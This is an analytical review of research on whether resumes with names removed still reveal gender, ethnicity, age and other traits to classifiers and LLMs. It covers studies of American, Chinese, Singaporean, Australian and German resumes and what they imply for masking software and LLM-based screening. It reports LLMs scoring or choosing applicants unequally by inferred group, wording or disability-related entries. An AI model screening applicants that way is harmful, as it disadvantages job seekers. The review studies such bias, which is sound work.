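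The later drop occurs because men and women in the same occupation often do different work. *The Resume Paradox* (Minot, Maier and colleagues, 2023) drew on a collection of more than 200 million American resumes and compared the words that men and women used within each occupation. Among software developers, "requirements", "cases" and "tests" were more common on women's resumes, and "embedded" and "hardware" on men's, probably because more women work in quality assurance and more men work on software that controls hardware. Female lawyers more often mentioned "guardianship", and male lawyers "intellectual" and "secrets", as in intellectual property and trade secrets. The gender labels were inferred rather than self-reported, so some will be wrong, but the pattern is plausible. Deleting a word like "embedded" therefore removes evidence of whether the applicant can do the job along with a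 clue to gender.

A second explanation is that the recruiters may have been biased. The callback model was trained to predict their decisions, so if they favoured men, a model that can't tell men from women would predict those decisions less accurately. Part of the drop in performance would then come from removing that bias. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because there was no independent measure of which applicants were good.

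### What a retrained classifier recovers

A larger problem with the 40,000 deletions is that the researchers made them only in the test resumes. They had trained a new classifier at each earlier stage, but from this point on they kept using the BigBird model trained on the fuller text.

This matters because retraining shifts weight onto the clues that remain, as in the Amazon example. If "Grace" and "Hopper" always appear together, a classifier may rely on "Grace" alone. Deleting "Grace" would defeat that classifier, but a retrained one would use "Hopper". For an employer who trains a screening model on masked resumes, the AUROCs in the second table may therefore be too low and the 12 percent figure too optimistic. The callback model was not retrained either, and the deletions might have reduced its performance less if it had been.

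An older experiment shows signs of this shift. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short online biographies and trained models to predict each person's occupation from text with or without first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr". The neural network trained without them gave more weight to the word "women" in every occupation. These were attention weights, which are only a rough guide to what a network relies on, but the change is what one would expect if the network were using "women" in place of the missing pronouns.

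Replacing gendered words with neutral ones can also leave gender information in the text. In *Bias Aware AI*, a University at Buffalo report, Saran and George edited Wikipedia biographies and New York Times obituaries in three steps. They replaced titles with "Mx.", then pronouns with "they", and finally names with "This person" and gendered nouns with neutral ones, so "actor" and "actress" both became "performer". A word-count model trained on the edited text treated "performer" and "consort" as signs that the subject was a woman.

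The report also directly compares the two ways of testing. On one set of biographies, a word-count model trained on lightly edited text guessed gender correctly in 84.4 percent of fully edited biographies, while a model trained on fully edited text was correct in 86.5 percent. (The accompanying prose describes the comparison the other way round, but these are the report's figures.) Because 83 percent of the people in that collection were men, always answering "male" would score about 83 percent, and retraining more than doubled the margin over that baseline.

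Experiments on job documents that retrained the model after removing text have removed far less of it. For *Professional Presentation and Projected Power* (2022), Yang, Njoto and colleagues paid American workers to submit a CV as if for their next promotion, copying from their real one, and kept 1,789 of the CVs. On a subset with equal numbers of men and women in each of 16 occupations, a logistic regression predicted gender with a macro-F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.48 for random guessing. The score was still 0.66 when the researchers removed names and pronouns and retrained the model, and when they also removed every named organisation and place. This is limited evidence about the effect of removing names, because the researchers had told participants to leave out their own names and their employers' names, so there was less to remove.

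In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) retrained a model after masking words that indicate gender. The IT study lacks a test like this. They first changed every explicitly male word to its female equivalent in 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology programme, so that each letter seemed to be about a woman. A small transformer's macro-F1 for predicting gender fell from 0.999 to 0.577. They then masked the ten most telling nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender, such as "humanitarian" for women and "combat" for men. After retraining, the model scored 0.55.

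That is a small drop from a low starting point. Guessing at random in proportion to the groups would score about 0.50. Because 69 percent of the letters were about men, a model that answered "male" every time would have scored slightly higher than the accuracies of up to 68 percent that the paper treats as significant leakage. Llama 2, one of the three models, answered "male" almost every time. The edited letters still contain some information about gender, but much less than the resumes do. None of these experiments comes near 40,000 deletions, so it is still unknown how much a retrained classifier would recover after that many.

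### Other occupations and other kinds of text

The closest comparison to the figure of about 74 percent for IT applicants in the United States comes from China. In *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed 6.9 million resumes collected from recruitment websites in 2014 and 2015. They used only the passage in which applicants summarised their work experience, with no name or list of hobbies. A language model fine-tuned on these passages guessed gender correctly 80 percent of the time when the sample had equal numbers of men and women. When the researchers also balanced the two groups by occupation, degree and age, accuracy fell to 72 percent.

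De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a similar test on their biographies, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations in the training set. Without names, pronouns and titles, a word-count model predicted gender correctly 65.5 percent of the time and a neural network 68.2 percent. These biographies had a median length of only 72 words and punctuation marks, much shorter than a resume. The results across studies are fairly consistent, including the 0.66 from American CVs, where the training set was tiny. When men and women are roughly matched on occupation, a classifier predicts gender correctly in about two-thirds to three-quarters of cases, with higher figures in the studies that had more text and more training data.

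These datasets differ more in which clues reveal gender than in how much gender information they contain. In the Chinese resumes, women wrote longer sentences and used a wider vocabulary, while men wrote longer resumes and mentioned places and quantities more often. The embeddings placed "art", "infant" and "education" closer to "woman", and "car" and Arabic numerals closer to "man". In the American CVs, Yang and colleagues found that women used more verbs that put the writer in a weaker position, such as "assist", "learn" and "serve", even after accounting for occupation and length. Women's education sections were also 15 percent longer. Some of this may reflect rank rather than style, because the women tended to hold more junior posts within each occupation.

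Gender clues also vary with the job. *Natural Language Processing in Resume Data*, a Utrecht University thesis that used the same CVs, found that women wrote in a less typically feminine way in male-dominated occupations, and men in a less typically masculine way in female-dominated ones. Older kinds of classifier did worse in occupations strongly dominated by either gender, but two newer transformers performed steadily across occupations. A masking list based on nurses' resumes could easily miss gender clues in engineers' resumes.

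Qu and colleagues found that gender was harder to predict for applicants with higher degrees. It was also harder to predict from resumes than from social media posts, and hardest from abstracts of scientific papers. They attribute both patterns to standardised writing and suggest that applicants use standard templates. The recommendation letters fit this explanation, since they were all for one specialty and followed the genre's conventions.

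Biographies and obituaries are at the high end of the range. On a set of Wikipedia biographies in which 70 percent of the subjects were men, Saran and George report that a word-count model was still right 92.7 percent of the time after all three steps. In the obituaries, the word "air" was one of the strongest signs of a man, and 42 percent of its appearances in men's obituaries were in the phrase "air force". Resumes contain less about marriages, wars and sports careers than these texts do, so the very high accuracies on biographies shouldn't be applied to hiring. One finding does apply directly to masking software. About a fifth of LLaMA-2's explanations for its guesses cited a leftover part of a name, often because the name-removal tool had missed a multi-part or non-Western one. These explanations don't prove what drove the guesses, but they do show that parts of names were still in the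 text.

Recovering gender from a text is only the first of the four claims, but the biographies also provide some evidence about outcomes. With names and pronouns present, the word-count model of De-Arteaga and colleagues correctly classified 71 percent of male surgeons but only 54.5 percent of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6 percent of the surgeons but 11.6 percent of those correctly classified. A recruiter who used such a model to search for surgeons would make an existing imbalance worse. Removing names, pronouns and titles narrowed the gaps across occupations and left accuracy about the same. However, the models still tended to miss women in occupations with few women and men in occupations with few men. The correlation between the gap and women's share of the occupation fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

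### Ethnicity and age

Much less is known about ethnicity. Parasurama told Goizueta Business School that there was "surprisingly very little we know" about whether AI can predict race from a resume as easily as gender. He thought predicting race was technically feasible but harder, because the cues vary so much and the categories change from country to country. Religion, for example, matters far more in India than in the United States. Most of the evidence on ethnicity comes from invented resumes, like those of Tan and colleagues, in which the researchers chose the clues, so it can't show how often real applicants leave them.

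Nobody seems to have published a stepwise removal experiment for age either, but the main clue to age, the graduation year, can be used without machine learning. Unless they were a mature student, someone who finished a first degree in 1998 was probably about 22 at the time and would be about 50 in 2026. Work history gives a minimum age, since a person who started work in 1998 can hardly be younger than 44 in 2026. *10 resume mistakes that make you look old* (U.S. News & World Report, 2017) lists graduation years among the details that reveal an applicant's age.

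An LLM can easily follow the same reasoning. *GraphProfiler* (2026), which studied how much a model can infer about people from their online posts, instructed its model to look first for a stated age, then for timelines such as graduation years and years in a career, and not to rely on writing style alone. The study didn't use resumes, but resumes consist mostly of such timelines.

According to Munis (2026), jobseekers in their thirties and forties have begun cutting their resumes to the last ten years, but many companies require a graduation year, which still indicates their age. Even without that date, if the earliest job listed is head of a department, the applicant clearly had an earlier career. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that language models could judge an applicant's seniority from the wording of a resume, even when the resume overstated their experience. Seniority can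 serve as a proxy for age because the two often go together, although some people rise quickly and others change careers at 45.

Masking dates is harder than masking names because employers have a legitimate interest in experience. Software could replace "1998–2004" with "six years", but jobs of six, nine and thirteen years still add up to a 28-year career, which suggests the applicant's age. Hiding the total would also hide how much experience the applicant has.

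Resumes can also reveal age without dates. In *Implicit Age Cues in Resumes* (2017), 610 human resources professionals rated resumes with either older- or younger-sounding first names and either old-fashioned or modern activities. Applicants who seemed older got lower ratings, especially from older raters. Leaving out the date of birth lowered ratings overall. A model would have access to the same cues, though it might respond to them differently than these human raters did.

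## What do language models infer from languages, hobbies and community work?

Researchers can write resumes themselves and change one part at a time to find out which line leads an LLM to guess a protected characteristic, and how that line affects the applicant's score. Large collections of real resumes can show how much a text reveals, but they don't easily isolate the effect of a single line. Tan and colleagues (2026) tested nameless Singaporean resumes this way, and Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested nameless Australian ones. The LLMs in both experiments usually recognised the ethnic group that the researchers had in mind. In the Singaporean experiment they also ranked some groups above others, while in the Australian one their scores barely differed between groups.

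### Forty versions of each resume

Tan and colleagues collected 100 Singaporean job adverts, five for each of 20 occupations, and excluded any that asked for a particular language or ethnicity. For each advert, an LLM wrote a resume for a plausible applicant who had less experience than the employer wanted and lacked one secondary skill. These weaknesses kept the resumes from all scoring near the maximum.

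The researchers then made 40 versions of each resume by adding four lines at the end, for languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They made five versions for each of eight groups: men and women who were Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian. One of the Chinese men spoke English and Mandarin, led hardware for a robotics club, repaired electronics as a volunteer and built custom PCs. One of the Malay women spoke English and Malay, did Malay dance, taught traditional dance to children and performed at weddings. A neutral 41st version of each resume had none of the four lines.

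When asked, LLMs could name each applicant's group almost perfectly. To see which resume lines made this possible, the researchers removed hobbies, then volunteering, then activities, then languages. The table shows the macro-F1 for gender at each stage for the highest- and lowest-scoring models.

| Added lines on the resume | Highest-scoring model | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.472 | 0.237 |
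| Languages | 0.474 | 0.246 |
| Languages, activities | 0.774 | 0.579 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.861 | 0.676 |
| All four | 0.980 | 0.911 |

Gemini's first two scores are well below what random guessing between two genders would give, probably because it could also answer "unsure". Languages revealed nothing about gender because men and women of the same group mostly spoke the same ones. Activities made the largest difference, but they were also the first gendered line to appear, when scores had the most room to improve.

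The models inferred ethnicity almost entirely from the languages line. Gemini's macro-F1 was 0.107 with no added lines and 0.882 with languages alone. The other model reached about 0.97 with languages alone.

People did about as well as the models. Tan and colleagues showed 32 working professionals in Singapore five resumes each and uncovered the four lines one at a time. The volunteers' F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.96 for gender and from 0.20 to 1.00 for ethnicity between seeing none of the lines and seeing all four. These scores must leave out most of the cases where someone declined to guess, which still happened for gender on 22.5 percent of resumes when every line was visible. The LLMs were less free to decline, since the researchers told them to guess from stereotypes and to answer "unsure" only if a resume had no markers at all. Although 29 of the 32 volunteers were Chinese, they recognised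 Caucasian markers slightly better than Chinese ones. A human recruiter who reads a resume like these without a name can therefore infer much the same things as an LLM.

### Recovery without the languages line

Because Tan and colleagues removed languages last, every resume that had any added lines still had its languages line. The better model already scored about 0.97 for ethnicity from that line alone, so the other three lines could raise the score by at most 0.03. The LLM test included no resumes that kept activities or hobbies but lacked languages, so it can't show what those lines reveal by themselves. The volunteers did see such resumes, because languages appeared last in their version, and their guesses improved as more lines appeared. But their guesses reflect what people in Singapore know, and an LLM might infer more or less from the same lines.

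If languages were the only strong clue to ethnicity on a resume, masking software could largely prevent models from inferring it with a simple rule that deletes the languages field.

To test what language models infer from hobbies and community work, Chen and Xiao wrote 20 resumes for four professional occupations in Sydney. Every resume had the same language entry, English at a professional level. They made 31 versions of each resume, 620 in total, which differed only in a passage about community involvement, activities and interests. One passage was neutral. The other 30 pointed to an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background through explicit cues, cues from community life or subtle cues, with two passages for each combination of background and cue type.

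Nine open-weight LLMs, which anyone can download and run, classified each resume as one of the five backgrounds or "cannot determine". On average, they picked the intended background 75.7 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. All nine were right every time when the cues were explicit. With subtle cues, the best model was right 69.0 percent of the time and the worst 8.6 percent. Deleting the languages field would therefore leave much information about ethnicity in resumes like these, and the only sure way to remove that information would be to delete the whole passage.

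Chen and Xiao also report that models tended to name a background even when the cues were subtle, instead of answering "cannot determine". A model that does this and often misreads the cues will put many applicants in the wrong group. If it also uses these guesses to score applicants, someone could lose points for an ethnicity they don't have.

All nine models would have appeared equally good at inferring these characteristics if the test had used only explicit cues. The Singapore study used mostly strong markers, which may be why its scores were nearly perfect.

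LLMs also identify some groups more reliably than others. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) added names, pronouns, descriptive phrases and a clause about affiliations to 2,484 American-style resumes. In the Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions, the clause also mentioned a language. On a sample of 504 versions, four LLMs identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants as intended in at least 98.5 percent of their answers. They identified Native American applicants in 48 percent and White applicants in only 8 percent, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. The clause for White applicants mentioned a university alumni network and local volunteer mentoring, which could describe almost anyone. If real resumes are like this, models will recognise minority applicants more reliably than White applicants.

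### Cues chosen to be recognised

In both the Singaporean and the Australian experiment, the correct answer was whatever the researchers intended a passage to signal. An applicant in Tan and colleagues' data counts as a Malay woman because the researchers gave her markers that people in Singapore associate with Malay women. An LLM that names the same group has learned the same associations, but its answer doesn't show how many real Malay women have those hobbies or would list them on a resume.

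Suppose that 5 percent of real Malay applicants mention something as telling as silat, a Malay martial art, and that a model labels all of them Malay and every other applicant Chinese. Its recall for Malay applicants would be 0.05 on the real resumes but 1 on invented resumes that all mention silat. The invented sets also leave out people who don't fit the stereotype, such as a Chinese man who practises silat, whom the model would label Malay.

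The prompt in the Singapore study made guessing even easier because it included a worked example in which Italian, Spanish and rugby indicated a Caucasian man. One of the Caucasian men in the test captained a rugby team and spoke French and Spanish.

The high recovery rates in these studies are therefore partly due to the researchers' choice of recognisable cues. Classifiers guessed gender correctly much less often on real resumes, and there is no comparable figure for ethnicity. Chen and Xiao's subtle cues may come closest to what an ordinary applicant would write, but they were also written to signal a group.

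### Whom the models preferred in Singapore

Tan and colleagues used two tests to see whether the added lines affected hiring decisions, and ran both on 18 LLMs. In the paired comparison, the model was given a job advert, a resume with added lines and the neutral version of the same resume, and picked the stronger candidate or declared a tie. If the added lines made no difference, the win rate would be 0.5. The resumes with added lines had a win rate of about 0.6, so having the section was an advantage. The advantage varied by group. In occupations with a balance of men and women, the win rate was 0.648 for Chinese versions, 0.608 for Caucasian, 0.593 for Malay and 0.580 for Indian ones.

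In the other test, the model scored each resume separately on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers summarised the results with the Top-Score Rate, the share of jobs for which a group's resumes received the highest score given to any version. If the added lines made no difference, all 41 versions would tie and every group would have a rate of 100 percent. The average rate was about 30 percent, and the gap between the best and worst groups averaged 6.3 percentage points.

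The Top-Score Rate is very sensitive to small differences. If a model gives 40 versions of a resume 72 points and one version 73, only that one has the top score and the other 40 count as failures. This way of counting is realistic if the employer interviews only the highest scorer. If the employer interviews everyone above 70, the extra point doesn't affect who gets an interview. The score gaps in the Singapore study were small. When the models weren't asked for reasons, no group's average score was more than about 2.3 percent above or below the model's overall average, which is roughly a point and a half for a model that averages between 65 and 69.

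These small gaps were fairly consistent across models. Chinese men came first most often in both tests, with an average rank of 1.32 out of eight in the paired comparison and 2.25 in the scoring. Indian applicants did worst in the comparison and Malay women did worst in the scoring. In the scoring, men ranked about one place above women in all four ethnic groups. In the comparison, men ranked higher among Chinese and Caucasian applicants, but women ranked higher among Indian and Malay applicants. The models' agreement on the order of the groups, measured by Kendall's W, ranged from 0.42 to 0.73, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

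However, agreement between models doesn't show that they were responding to ethnicity. All 18 received the same five sets of markers for each group, and the sets differ in more than ethnicity. A position of responsibility, such as captain, president or section leader, appears in seven of the ten Chinese sets, three of the ten Caucasian sets, one of the ten Indian sets and none of the Malay sets. Favoring leadership alone would rank the four ethnicities in nearly the order that Tan and colleagues found.

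The researchers considered whether some markers looked more relevant to the job than others. The first of their two replies is that the ethnic groups ranked in much the same order in occupations dominated by men, in those dominated by women and in balanced ones. This is better evidence against job relevance for robotics clubs, which matter more for some jobs than others, than for leadership, which many employers value. The order of the eight groups was less stable than that of the four ethnicities. Chinese men ranked first in 15 of the 18 models for balanced occupations, but in only 4 of the 18 for occupations dominated by women.

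The stronger reply is an experiment in which the resumes differed from the neutral version only in the languages line. Four models compared the resumes in pairs for 98 jobs, with each pair presented in both orders. All four chose the Chinese version most often. The effect of language alone was substantial for GPT-5 mini, with a gap of 0.133 between the best and worst groups, but negligible for Mistral Small 3.2, with a gap of 0.008. None of the adverts required a language, but a model might still treat Mandarin as more useful to a Singaporean employer than Tamil or Malay, without inferring ethnicity.

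Keita and colleagues provide clearer evidence that wording alone can affect the outcome. They asked LLMs to estimate applicants' salaries. For 300 resumes, they varied the line with the name, title and pronouns separately from a set of descriptive phrases, which included "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. When only the phrases changed, all four models gave higher estimates for the masculine ones, whether the prompt described the model as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert. When only the name line changed, a man's name line raised the estimate in three of the four models with the recruiter prompt and in one with the expert prompt. Masking would remove the name line but leave the phrases. Some of the phrases may be relevant to pay, since technical leads often earn more, but they would still put women at a disadvantage if women use the feminine ones more often.

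Asking for reasons did not make the models in the Singapore study fairer. Tan and colleagues repeated both tests, this time telling the models to write two or three sentences of explanation before each verdict. The average gap between the best and worst groups rose slightly, from 0.065 to 0.072 in the comparison and from 0.063 to 0.072 in the scoring. Some models improved and others got worse, and statistical tests showed no consistent direction. These results are too weak to show that explanations increase bias, but they give no sign that explanations reduce it. A model can usually give an acceptable reason for a preference, for instance that a robotics club shows technical interest, so requiring a reason does little to limit which candidates it prefers.

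### What happens when a model must choose

Chen and Xiao ran a similar paired comparison of resumes with and without the passage about activities and interests. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94 percent of cases. When they couldn't, the models overwhelmingly chose whichever resume came first. They also preferred the resume with the passage. The neutral version won 64.8 percent of its comparisons, while the versions with ethnic cues, including Anglo ones, won between 58.8 and 63.4 percent.

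Chen and Xiao conclude that forcing the models to choose between minority and Anglo versions created what looked like severe discrimination. The selection-rate ratio, which is how often the models selected the minority version divided by how often they selected the Anglo version, was 0.39. A model would have this ratio if it picked the minority version 28 percent of the time and the Anglo version 72 percent. The difference disappeared when the researchers allowed ties.

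"Created" may be too strong. A habit of choosing the first resume can't produce such a ratio if every pair appears in both orders, since each version then wins half the time. If Chen and Xiao ran both orders here, as they did in the comparison with the shorter resume, something in the texts must have produced the ratio. One possible cause is a slight preference for the Anglo version. Suppose a model would give the Anglo version 80.1 points and the Vietnamese version 80.0. If it has to name a winner, it could choose the Anglo version every time, but if it can declare a tie, the difference has no effect. The cause may instead be an incidental difference in wording unrelated to ethnicity, since there were only two passages for each group at each strength.

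A forced choice therefore measures the size of a preference poorly, because even a trivial preference can produce a lopsided result. But that preference can still decide who gets an interview when an employer has one slot left and makes an LLM choose between two equal candidates.

Ties are also hard to interpret. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five LLMs to rank four applications that were identical except for names that signalled different races. The models could declare ties, and did so every time, both in this version and in one where the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked what the request had been for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time, even in the version about hobbies and neighbourhoods. The experiment can't show whether the models tied the applicants because they had no preference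 or because they recognised the test, and the same doubt applies to the ties in Chen and Xiao's study.

When Vohra and Ravikiran mixed applications of different quality, the models stopped producing ties and the effect of race was too small to detect. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, at least comparable to any demographic effect they measured. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) also found that the order of two resumes significantly changed which one an LLM preferred. The four models they tested showed little or no bias in response to names, including Indian surnames associated with legally protected castes. Both studies signalled identity mainly through names, so they provide more evidence about position effects than about hobbies and community work.

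Chen and Xiao's remaining tests found almost nothing. In the shortlisting test, most models shortlisted every applicant. When the models scored applicants from 0 to 100, any common difference between minority and Anglo versions was smaller than 0.13 points. The Top-Score Rates were too imprecise to be useful, and the order of the groups changed from model to model.

### Why the two studies disagree

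Forced choice doesn't explain the disagreement, because Tan and colleagues allowed ties and still found differences. The shorter baseline resume doesn't explain it either. Comparing every version with a resume that lacks the section raises all the win rates above 0.5, but the Chinese and Malay versions were compared with the same baseline. The baseline could matter only indirectly, if some groups' sections looked fuller or more impressive than others, as the count of leadership positions suggests they did. Position effects would also largely cancel out if the main comparison presented the resumes in both orders, as the languages test did.

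The languages listed on the resumes may better explain why the results differed between Singapore and Australia. In Singapore, they differed between groups, and this alone was enough to produce a gap. In Australia, Chen and Xiao listed the same languages on every resume so that they could study the other cues, which also removed one possible cause of unequal outcomes.

The studies also differ in what they could detect. Chen and Xiao had only 20 base resumes, so a single resume changes a version's Top-Score Rate by five percentage points, and they could hardly have detected a gap of about six percentage points like the one in Singapore. Their limit of 0.13 points on scores is much tighter, but it applies only to an effect shared across models. If one model takes a point off Vietnamese applicants' scores and another adds a point, the shared effect is zero, even though each model treats these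 applicants differently. Both studies could therefore be consistent with a gap of about a point within a particular model, which is roughly what Tan and colleagues found.

The applicants' strength may also have mattered. The Australian resumes met all of the mandatory requirements and most of the desirable ones, so it is unsurprising that most models shortlisted everyone. Tan and colleagues' applicants were weaker, and irrelevant details might count for more when the decision is close. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) offers some evidence against this idea. In its audit of three LLMs, bias by race and gender stayed very small even with weaker candidates, a more relaxed prompt and added language about cultural fit.

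The choice of models probably explains part of the difference, although small models are not always fairer. Tan and colleagues' Singapore study tested 18 LLMs, ten of them proprietary, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Chen and Xiao used open-weight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. Four of the models in the Singapore study fall in that size range. Averaged over all the tests in that study, the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.035 for Qwen3-8B, 0.039 for Qwen3-14B and 0.043 for Mistral Small 3.2, compared with an average of 0.068 for all 18 models. But the fourth, Gemma 3 12B, had the largest gap of the 18, at 0.120. Qwen3-14B appears in both studies, and its small gap in Singapore makes the weak result in Australia less surprising.

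Results may not carry over to later models either. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen LLMs on 24,024 paired job applications each and found that racial bias reversed direction between model generations. An employer who relies on a published audit of an older model might therefore guard against the wrong bias.

The two studies suggest that LLMs can recognise ethnic cues in masked resumes and that some LLMs score resumes with certain cues slightly higher than others. These small differences matter most when an employer ranks many similar applicants and takes only the top few. It remains unclear how much of the difference in Singapore was due to ethnicity, how much to language skills, and how much to leadership roles such as captain or president.

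### Religion, class and disability

The Singapore study mixes religious cues with ethnic ones. Three of the ten Malay sets mention a mosque and three of the ten Indian sets mention a temple, while none of the Chinese or Caucasian sets mentions a place of worship. The low ranks of Malay and Indian applicants could partly be a response to religion, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of religion and ethnicity. Other audits test religion more directly but use cues that masking would remove. For example, the hiring test in *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias, signals identity through the applicant's name.

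In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) asked nine LLMs for advice on salaries, raises and prices on behalf of technology workers in India. Each prompt explicitly named one attribute, such as a caste, a religion or a disability. The recommended amounts differed by an average of 20.2 percent between prompts that were otherwise identical. This average counts differences in either direction, so erratic answers raise it as much as a steady bias would. The study shows that LLMs can respond strongly to an attribute they have been told about, but it did not test whether they respond as strongly to one they would have to infer, for example from volunteering at a temple.

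Class may best illustrate that difference. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested eight LLMs with Chilean surnames, some of which are concentrated in Santiago's elite neighbourhoods. The models first divided 100 points of probability among possible kinds of school and university for a person with a given surname. Seven of the eight gave significantly more points to high-status options for elite surnames than for common ones, and Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 62 more. The models then scored applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, with identical evidence under different surnames. Elite surnames made almost no difference to the scores. For five models, including Gemini, the results ruled out an effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the other three showed no consistent advantage for elite surnames.

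Across the eight models, the correlation between how strongly a model associated surnames with status and how much this affected its decisions was 0.20. With so few models, the true correlation could be much higher or lower. But Gemini's results show that a model can strongly associate a surname with high status and hardly use it in decisions. Masking would remove a surname but not a hobby that suggests wealth. The Caucasian sets in the Singapore study include dressage and a sailing club, so class may also have affected its results.

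The evidence on disability points the other way. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to rank a resume against the same resume with four disability-related additions: a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel presentation and a membership. GPT-4 was biased against the version with the additions. This is more striking than a model ranking one hobby below another, because the additions were achievements, and the models in Singapore and Australia tended to prefer the resume with more on it. GPT-4 is now an old model, and later ones may behave differently, though *Minimal But Conditional*, a July 2026 audit, found that the one open-weight model it tested still reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

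Withholding the information may not protect applicants either. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) tested LLMs on candidates with identical qualifications but different answers to an employer's question about disability. The models consistently favoured candidates who said they had no disability and were less likely to select those who declined to answer, even though declining reveals nothing definite. An employer who passes such answers to an LLM would therefore need to remove the question for everyone, because a blank can itself become a cue when other applicants have answered.

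## Does AI-written resume text reveal gender after the name is removed?

People who ask a chatbot to write or polish a resume often give it their name, and hiring platforms also use LLMs to summarise and restructure applications. If the LLM words a resume differently for Daniela than for Daniel, the difference remains after the name is deleted. The text can then reveal gender even if the name was the only thing the applicant supplied that indicated it.

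Gender clues in AI-written resume text come from the LLM's response to a name, whereas netball on a resume reflects something the applicant did. A man who gave the chatbot a woman's name would get the resume it writes for women. Researchers can therefore test for these clues by keeping the facts the same and changing only the name. *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) examined how GPT-3.5 scored resumes under 32 names in one study and how it wrote resumes for different names in another.

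### Thirty profiles and forty names

*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* used questionnaires from Chemistree, a German job-matching company, in which real jobseekers had ticked their skills, experience and preferences. The data contained no names, ages, genders, employers or dates. The researchers picked 30 of these profiles at random and invented 40 names, ten each for German men, German women, Turkish men and Turkish women. Each man shared a surname with a woman, such as Marcel and Ramona Popp or Emre and Havva Eren, and everyone's age was set to 40.

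Each LLM wrote a German resume for every combination of profile and name, 1,200 in all. The prompt instructed the LLMs to fill in missing details realistically, so they had a lot to invent.

The researchers then masked the resumes by deleting the personal details and any other mention of the name. Many German job titles show gender, so they also changed "Beraterin" (a female consultant) to "Berater", and replaced both "Kaufmann" (salesman) and "Kauffrau" (saleswoman) with "Kauf-mann/-frau".

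Finally, they trained a leakage classifier on the masked text. It was a logistic regression on word counts, with a penalty that sets the weights of all but the most useful words to zero. They trained it on resumes from 24 profiles, tested it on resumes from the other six, and repeated this 30 times with different splits.

| LLM that wrote the resumes | Gender: correct guesses | Gender: AUROC | German or Turkish name: AUROC |
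|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 0.900 | 0.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 0.915 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.6% | 0.683 | 0.499 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 0.754 | 0.503 |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.7% | 0.686 | 0.579 |

Text from larger Qwen models did not consistently reveal more about gender. The Qwen figures are for a setting in which the model picks each word or word fragment from the 20 most likely candidates. When the researchers raised that number to 64, the AUROC for gender fell for all three model sizes, for example from 0.754 to 0.704 for Qwen3-8B. More random word choice probably makes a model's writing patterns less clear.

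On average, the classifier used only about five words for GPT-4o-mini and seven for Gemini. In the American IT resumes that Parasurama and Sedoc studied, by contrast, a classifier could still predict gender after they deleted 10,000 terms.

### A choice between neutral words

The most useful word for inferring gender was "Fachkraft", a German word for a specialist of any gender. German also commonly uses "Fachmann" for a man and "Fachfrau" for a woman. The masking software merged those two into "Fach-mann/-frau" but left "Fachkraft" unchanged because it was already neutral.

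For GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Qwen3-8B, the classifier treated "Fachkraft" as a sign of a woman's name in all 30 runs. For GPT-4o-mini, it also treated "Fach-mann/-frau" as a sign of a man's name in all 30. In a hypothetical example of how two neutral terms can reveal gender, an LLM writes resumes for 100 men and 100 women, using at most one of these terms in each.

| Word the LLM wrote | After masking | Men | Women |
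|---|---|---|---|
| Fachmann | Fach-mann/-frau | 70 | 0 |
| Fachfrau | Fach-mann/-frau | 0 | 5 |
| Fachkraft | Fachkraft | 10 | 75 |
| None of them | – | 20 | 20 |

After masking, "Fach-mann/-frau" appears on the resumes of 70 men and 5 women, and "Fachkraft" on those of 10 men and 75 women. A classifier that guesses "man" for the first and "woman" for the second is right about 145 of these 160 people. If it guesses at random for the other 40, it will get about 165 out of 200 right, or 82.5 percent. The actual classifier was also 82.5 percent accurate for GPT-4o-mini, though it used a few other words as well.

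The masking failed because the LLM tended to use a gendered word for men and an inclusive one for women. Merging "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" would have erased the difference if the LLM had written "Fachfrau" for women as often as it wrote "Fachmann" for men.

Merging all three words would solve this problem, but other LLMs use different words for men. Gemini used "Profi", short for professional. Qwen3-8B used "Sport" and "ergebnisorientiert" (goal-oriented) more often in men's resumes. A standard list of stereotypically gendered words would not have caught "Fachkraft". The researchers counted words from established German lists of assertive and social language and found no consistent difference between men's and women's resumes.

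Words other than the few the classifier selected may also reveal gender. If several words carry the same information, this kind of penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest. A classifier retrained after the merge might select some of the others.

### Why Turkish names left so little trace

The classifier could hardly tell resumes written for Turkish names from those written for German names. In GPT-4o-mini's resumes, the word the classifier selected most often was "Muttersprache" (mother tongue), mainly from phrases such as "Türkisch (Muttersprache)". The LLM apparently gave some applicants a native language because of their names. That phrase is nearly conclusive evidence of which group a resume belongs to, but it appears on too few resumes to affect the AUROC much.

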